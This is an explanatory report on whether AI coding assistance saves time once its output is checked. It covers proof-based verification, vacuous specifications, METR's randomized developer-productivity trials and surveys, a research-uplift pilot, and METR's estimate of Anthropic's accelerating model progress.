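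The researchers started from existing test programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. They restated what each program should do as a mathematical property, and Claude wrote proofs, which a checking program called Rocq verified. For 239 of these test programs, the proofs establish that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs to trust them.

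The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of one type of computer running one thread at a time, and only for the parts of each library that the test programs reach. It doesn't cover whether the code does what its users want. The agent's text-slicing function could have had a proof like this and still duplicated code already in the library.

A valid proof can also establish almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for simple coding tasks in a language with a built-in proof checker, following another team's published method. The checker accepted 99.1% of them on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the checker had no claim about the result to test. Only 1.9% tied the result to a separately defined, precise specification of what the program must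 do.

The researchers' own system always makes that link, and 11 to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. One likely cause is a specification that is too weak. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the result to be zero or more. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes the proof checker. A reviewer who relies on a proof can skip much of the code but has to read the specification closely. This saves time only if the specification is easier to understand than the code.

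## Measuring whether AI still saves time once its work is checked

METR found that code can pass its tests and still need repair. Staff roughly estimated how long the repairs would take, but did not make them. A more direct way to learn whether AI saves time is to have people do real work with and without it and count the hours until the work is finished.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, typically bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools they chose, or none.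 Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers defined each task before the draw, so AI could not make them look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. They reported the time they spent before submitting a pull request and on any changes the reviewer asked for. This total includes their own checking and repair of AI output, but not the reviewer's time.

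Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. This figure allows for the AI tasks having been slightly harder by chance. Without that adjustment, the difference would be 34%. Nobody had expected a slowdown:

| Estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
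| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not the developers could use AI. But they were wrong about whether AI helped, and finishing the tasks hardly changed their minds. A team's impression that AI saves time, even counting the time spent checking its work, is therefore weak evidence that it does.

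### How much of the slowdown checking can explain

METR's staff labelled what the developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. In the usable recordings of tasks with AI, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In a survey, 75% said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

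A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. Reviewing and cleaning up takes 9% of the 119 minutes, or about 11 minutes. If developers could have skipped all of that and still produced the same work, the task would have taken about 108 minutes, still longer than without AI. Reviewing and cleaning up can therefore explain at most about 11 of the 19 extra minutes, a little over half of the slowdown.

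Review's share of the slowdown depends on how large the slowdown was, which is uncertain. If the true slowdown was 39%, review accounts for no more than a third of it. If it was 2%, review took longer than the whole delay, and AI would have saved time without the review.

The 9% probably leaves out some checking, because testing and debugging had a separate label, and running AI-written code to see whether it works is also a way of checking it. Developers can also lose time to bad suggestions before anyone reviews them. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw away the changes and wrote the code by hand.

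The developers' care seems to have protected their colleagues from worse code. The developers spent about as long on changes after review whether or not they had used AI, and METR found the pull requests similar in quality. In METR's studies of unaided agents, by contrast, nobody cleaned up the code before the reviewers saw it.

### Other causes of the slowdown

METR considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. One is the unreliability of the AI's output, which is what makes all this checking necessary. The other four are:

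- **Over-optimism.** Developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they believed it was helping.
- **Familiarity with the project.** The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task that developers knew best.
- **Large, complex projects.** The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and developers found that AI sometimes made stray changes in other parts of the code.
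- **Unwritten knowledge.** A developer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it, but the model has no way of knowing.

An expert can spot a bad change quickly but can also write a good one quickly, so AI has less time to save. AI can save more time on unfamiliar work, but the results are harder to judge. One developer, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI, but was also less able to tell whether the AI's solution was good.

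For ten other possible causes, the evidence was mixed or missing. The experiment may have encouraged people to use AI more than they normally would. AI may also have led them to do more than the task required, since they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use it. Waiting for the AI was another possible cause, but it took only 4% of their time. METR found evidence against the remaining six, including cheating, unfamiliar software and outdated models.

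All of this is tentative because 246 tasks are too few to separate the causes reliably. METR does not claim that AI slowed down most developers in 2025. Its results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in code the developer doesn't know.

### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents were becoming common. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

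This time, the estimates suggested that AI saved time. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. The central estimates correspond to speed-ups of 1.22-fold and 1.04-fold.

METR (2026) reports these results as a "speedup" of -18% and -4%. The minus sign means that tasks took less time, although a negative speedup would normally mean a slowdown. The estimate for the original developers went from 19% more time to 18% less, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes it as "essentially unchanged".

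### Why METR distrusts the new data

METR believes the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, because developers kept some of the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less attractive.

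Leaving out a few tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, so the actual bias may be smaller than in this example, but METR can't tell by how much.

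Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer can give an agent a task, work on something else for an hour, then spend 20 minutes reviewing the result. The task took 80 minutes if the developer counts that hour and 20 if they don't. If it would have taken an hour by hand, using the agent either cut the time by two thirds or increased it by a third. The problem is worse for someone who switches between several agents.

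Some developers also reported that the quality of their work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they used AI. In those cases, the times with and without AI are not for equivalent work. A developer who checks AI output less carefully will finish sooner, and the trial will count this as time saved even if a colleague has to find the faults later.

Neither trial measured the reviewing colleague's time. *Vibe Coding* cites data that Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than those gains. This suggests that some of the work moves from the author to the reviewer. The data do not come from a randomized trial, so changes other than AI may have contributed. Review time may also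 include hours when a pull request is waiting for a reviewer.

### What people report gaining

Surveys don't require people who are willing to work without AI. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording.

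The answers differ partly because AI leads people to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In an example from METR, someone spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. The whole week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI, so the person appears almost four times as fast, but the website may add little to the value of the work.

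Questions about value also account for time spent checking better than questions about speed do. In one question, METR asks how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Time spent reviewing bad output reduces what a person delivers in a month, so it should reduce their answer. Someone asked about speed may think only of how quickly the AI wrote the first draft.

Both kinds of answer may be too high. In the 2025 trial, people overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains.

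In the 2025 trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been without AI, but their time had actually risen to 119%. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If people in 2026 were wrong by the same factor, a reported threefold speed-up would actually be twofold. No one has tested whether the error is still that large, and it could have shrunk as the tools improved.

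The sample may also exaggerate the gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR asked respondents how they review AI's work but has not published an analysis of their answers, which could show whether people who report large gains also check less.

AI companies' own surveys have similar weaknesses. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because it was small and had coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

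### A pilot on a fixed research task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot whose design avoids several of the follow-up's problems. Everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. Everyone also had AI, either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a language model run faster. Counting only active time avoids the question of how to count the hours when an agent works alone.

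People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This shows that a better model can still save people a lot of time on research tasks where they work alongside it. It doesn't show how much time either model saves over working without AI, because it only compares the two models.

Checking was unusually easy on this task because a program can time the script, as with RE-Bench's speed tasks. The gain would probably be smaller on research that people have to judge. If half of the eight hours with the older model went on judging results, and the newer model sped up only the other half, the total would fall from 8 hours to 6.2, a speed-up of 1.3-fold instead of 1.8-fold.

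The newer model's results might also be easier to judge, which would shorten the checking. METR could test this by repeating the experiment on a task with no automatic score, such as writing a research report, and having experts grade the results without knowing which model was used.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR looked at the whole company's results rather than the time people spend on each task. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

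The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

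METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, it would have been about 1.2 times without AI's contribution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

If METR is right about AI's role, AI still saves Anthropic time after its work is checked. Any hours that staff spend reviewing agents' work slow the company's progress, so the measured pace already reflects them, whereas timing individual tasks can miss a colleague's review.

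However, the result applies most clearly to work that is easy to check. METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that it is unclear how far it extends to more complex work. The estimate is therefore narrower than AP's (2026) report that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Outsiders also can't examine much of the reasoning. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions but acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways. The published assessment does not show how employees divide their time between producing work and checking it.

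Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, according to METR's *Notes*, which suggests that this division has changed. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. But if a programmer used to spend an hour a day on review, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take eight hours. Unless review used to take very little time, Anthropic's staff are probably spending less time on each line, either because agents now do some of the reviewing or because people accept more code without a close look.
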